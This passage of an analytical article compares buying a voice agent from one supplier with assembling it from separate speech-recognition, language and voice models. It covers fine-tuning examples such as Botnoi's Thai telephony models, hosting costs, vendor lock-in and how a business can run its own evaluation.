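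NVIDIA offers Nemotron 3.5 ASR for live calls. NVIDIA's *How do I fine-tune a speech recognition model on domain-specific vocabulary* (2026) recommends that engineers start from the released weights, train on audio from their own field with NVIDIA's free software, and export the result in a format that the company's production servers can run.

NVIDIA also released Granary v2, a public collection that lists 463,062 hours of labelled speech in 48 languages. A company could mix some of it into its own training data to limit catastrophic forgetting, but coverage is very uneven across languages. Park (2026), writing for the Korean PyTorch community, found only about 8.9 hours of Korean, too little to tune a model for the language. A Korean business would need to supply nearly all the training data itself, including ordinary conversations.

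The best evidence that a company can fine-tune a speech model with live calls comes from Botnoi Group, a voicebot company in Thailand. *Domain-Adaptive ASR for Telephony AI Agents* (Bunyang, 2026) describes how Botnoi fine-tuned two of NVIDIA's older open models, with 180 million and 1 billion weights. It trained them on recordings from its live voicebots and on speech that people read from prompts. The engineers altered some of the audio to sound more like a phone line.

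Bunyang measured the character error rate, which is like the word error rate but counts characters. This suits Thai, which doesn't put spaces between words. On Botnoi's phone recordings, the rate fell from 23.31% to 9.04%. Training aimed at names and addresses cut the rate for those from 16.98% to 3.78%. The tuned models remained fast enough for live calls.

This is close to what ElevenLabs announced, including the use of recordings from live deployments, and Botnoi did it with models that anyone can download. The results are less informative about English, because the original models had to learn Thai as well as telephone speech and so had more room to improve than Scribe would have with a Scottish phone company's calls. Botnoi tested its models on its own recordings but published the test so others can try their models on it.

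A tuned model can be cheap to run if its server is heavily used. Daily's *Open source, multilingual transcription from NVIDIA* estimates that a $1.50-an-hour server running Nemotron 3.5 ASR can handle 200 voice agents at once, because callers talk for less than half of each call. At full capacity, that costs less than one cent per hour of each call. Mistral charges $0.008 a minute for live transcription, or 48 cents an hour.

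Few businesses have 200 callers on the line day and night. Suppose the phone company handles 20,000 five-minute calls a month, or 100,000 minutes. Mistral would charge $800 if it billed for each full call. A server running all month would cost $1,080 and sit idle most of the time. The server becomes cheaper above 135,000 minutes a month, or 27,000 calls, not counting the cost of an engineer to maintain it or a second server in case the first fails.

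A customer can also hire someone to run the model. The hosting company Baseten lets customers fine-tune NVIDIA's live transcription model on its service and recommends fine-tuning for specialist fields, unusual accents and languages with little training data. The customer depends on Baseten only for the servers, so it could take the tuned weights elsewhere if Baseten raised its prices, which isn't possible with a Microsoft voice.

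### The language model

Customers have the most freedom with the language model, because several good ones are open-weight and a voice agent can use almost any of them. ElevenLabs already lets a business connect a model from its own server. Mistral's agent service normally uses Mistral Small 4, and Le Recul notes that customers can replace the language model or the voice without rewriting the agent. A company could fine-tune a Qwen model for its booking calls and keep using that model after changing voice suppliers.

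A model built from open weights may not be open itself. Bartlett reports that Microsoft built Decision-1 from the open weights of Qwen3.5-9B but offers it only through online services. ElevenLabs might do the same with a customer's tuned model unless the customer's contract prevents it.

Fin instead trains its Apex models on conversations from many businesses and sells the models as part of its agent. A company with a few hundred calls a month can benefit from other companies' millions of calls, which tuning on its own data wouldn't allow. But it has to accept Fin's measure of success. If Fin trains for resolved conversations and a bank cares more about never giving wrong advice, the bank can write stricter instructions but can't change the reward.

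The shared approach also gives competitors the same advantage. Two phone companies that buy Fin's agent get a model that has learned from the customers of both. ElevenLabs promises a model that helps only the company whose calls trained it. This appeals more to large companies than to small ones, because a large company contributes more to a shared model than it gets back. Buyers considering other agent companies, such as Sierra and Decagon, may want to ask which approach they take.

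### Can users refine an agent that combines vendors?

Agent builders who combine several vendors' models can sometimes improve those models. Botnoi used another company's speech models in its voicebots and improved them with its own calls. A builder who combines Nemotron 3.5 ASR, a Qwen language model and a voice from ElevenLabs can tune the first two today. Staniszewski and Dabkowski's argument in September that such builders leave users "without a way to refine or improve the model outputs" therefore does not hold in general.

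ElevenLabs' own platform is another counterexample. Most of the language models on ElevenAgents come from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so an ordinary ElevenLabs agent already combines several vendors' models. Users can refine its output by editing instructions or connecting a model they have tuned. At the time of the criticism, ElevenLabs sold no service for tuning Scribe or a language model for one customer, while Microsoft's customers could already get custom models for two of the three stages.

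The criticism makes more sense for businesses that buy a finished agent than for those that build one. A dental practice that pays a small software firm for a receptionist agent may have no access to the models inside it, and the firm may not be able to tune them either if it rents closed models from three suppliers. If the agent keeps mishearing the dentist's name, the practice can only complain to the firm, which can add the name to a list but can't tune the model.

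To avoid that problem, the practice needs access to each stage, either directly or through someone who will make changes on its behalf. The number of vendors isn't the cause, since the practice would have the same problem with a single supplier that didn't offer tuning, but not with three that did.

### The case for one supplier

An agent's faults often begin in one stage and appear in another. For example, the speech-to-text model may transcribe "Leith" as "Keith", and the language model then passes the wrong address to the booking tool, which sends an engineer to the wrong place. With three suppliers, the phone company has to find the fault before it knows whom to call, and each supplier has an incentive to blame the others. A single supplier with the audio, the transcript and the tool's records can trace the whole sequence.

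It can also work out which stage is worth tuning. Suppose the speech-to-text model gets everything important right in 97% of calls, the language model in 94% and the text-to-speech model in 99%. If the errors are independent, the agent as a whole succeeds in

0.97 × 0.94 × 0.99 ≈ 90.3%

of calls. Raising the language model to 97% would increase this to 93.1%. A perfect voice would increase it only to 91.2%, even though the voice is what callers notice first. A supplier that sells only voices would have no reason to point this out.

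Training the stages to suit each other could help further. The language model can learn to handle the mistakes Scribe makes on the company's phone lines. It can also learn to write for Eleven v4, spelling out amounts in words and adding a tag for a calmer voice when it has to refuse a refund. With separate suppliers, the engineers would have to assemble this training data from several systems whose records may not match.

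With one supplier, the company also negotiates one contract, has only that supplier to explain to its callers, and gives its recordings to fewer organizations. Keeping the models close together can reduce delays between stages. The company also has less software to secure. In October, somebody released a version of LiteLLM, which many developers use to connect to different models, that stole passwords and access keys. It was available for about two hours, according to Bartlett, who advised users to replace every key that an affected machine could reach.

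These advantages depend on the supplier tracing faults across stages and training the models together. ElevenLabs has announced that its researchers will help with training, but not that they will do either of these things. If they tune only the language model and leave Scribe as it is, the customer will get a better language model but still have the usual problems with the other parts.

### The case for separate parts

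The main argument for keeping the parts separate is that models improve at different times. In the three months before December 2026, ElevenLabs released a new voice model and a new version of Scribe, Mistral released a new set of speech models, and NVIDIA released Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe. A company that can replace each part separately can adopt the improvements that matter to it. If its whole chain had been tuned together, it might have to retrain three models to benefit from an improvement in one.

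Mutual adaptation makes this worse, because the better the parts fit each other, the harder it is to replace one. Suppose the phone company sells a package called FibreMax, which Scribe tends to transcribe as "five racks". A language model trained on enough of these calls will learn that "five racks" means FibreMax, but that won't help if a new speech-to-text model writes "fibre mats" instead. Replacing the voice model causes a similar problem with the tags, because another company's model might read "calm, slower voice" aloud.

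Suppliers can also change their terms. A company that tuned Voxtral Realtime in the spring and planned to tune its successor found in October that it couldn't download the new model's weights. It could keep using the model it had because Mistral can't withdraw weights already on someone else's server, a protection that customers of a hosted model don't have.

Competition between suppliers also keeps prices down. Mistral charges $0.04 a minute for a complete agent with its smaller language model and $0.08 with a larger one, while ElevenLabs lists $0.08 for its agents, according to Le Recul. At 100,000 minutes a month, the phone company would save $4,000 a month with Mistral's cheaper option. Mistral isn't necessarily the better choice, because customers might dislike its voice or the smaller model might make more mistakes. A company can use the price difference in a negotiation only if it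 could realistically switch suppliers.

Separate parts are also easier to evaluate. A company that replaces only its speech-to-text model can compare the transcripts before and after. But if a supplier retrains all three models at once and the CSAT rises, nobody can tell which change was responsible, or whether one made things worse and the others made up for it. A single supplier can avoid this problem by changing one model at a time, and the customer should insist on it.

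### Choosing between them

A business with no machine-learning engineers will usually do better with one supplier. It can't train Nemotron itself, and the savings from a cheaper model would go to consultants. For the Dublin clinic, with 2,000 calls a month, even a large improvement in transcription wouldn't justify paying someone to maintain a server. It should look for a supplier that offers good term lists and a medical model, and consider tuning later.

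The phone company is in a stronger position if it has a few engineers. It could keep ElevenLabs for the voice, because switching suppliers would change how its agent sounds to every customer, and hold the language model's weights itself. The choice is less clear for transcription. At the company's volume of 20,000 calls a month, a hosted model is slightly cheaper than its own server, so training Nemotron is worthwhile only if it prevents enough errors to save the cost of the transcripts and the engineers' time.

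A large bank might reasonably choose separate parts from the start. It has the staff and the calls, and a regulator may ask how it would keep serving customers if a supplier failed. It could still buy ElevenLabs' tuning service for one stage, provided it received the weights of any open-weight model and kept a working alternative for the other stages.

In all three cases, the business should own the test. It can collect a few hundred calls, used with consent, and note the correct transcript, the right outcome and any mistake that would be serious for each one. It can then run every new or tuned model on those calls, whoever made it. The phone company might learn in a day that an untuned model from a new supplier handles "Leith" and "FibreMax" better than the one it spent three months training, but only if it has its own copy of the recordings.
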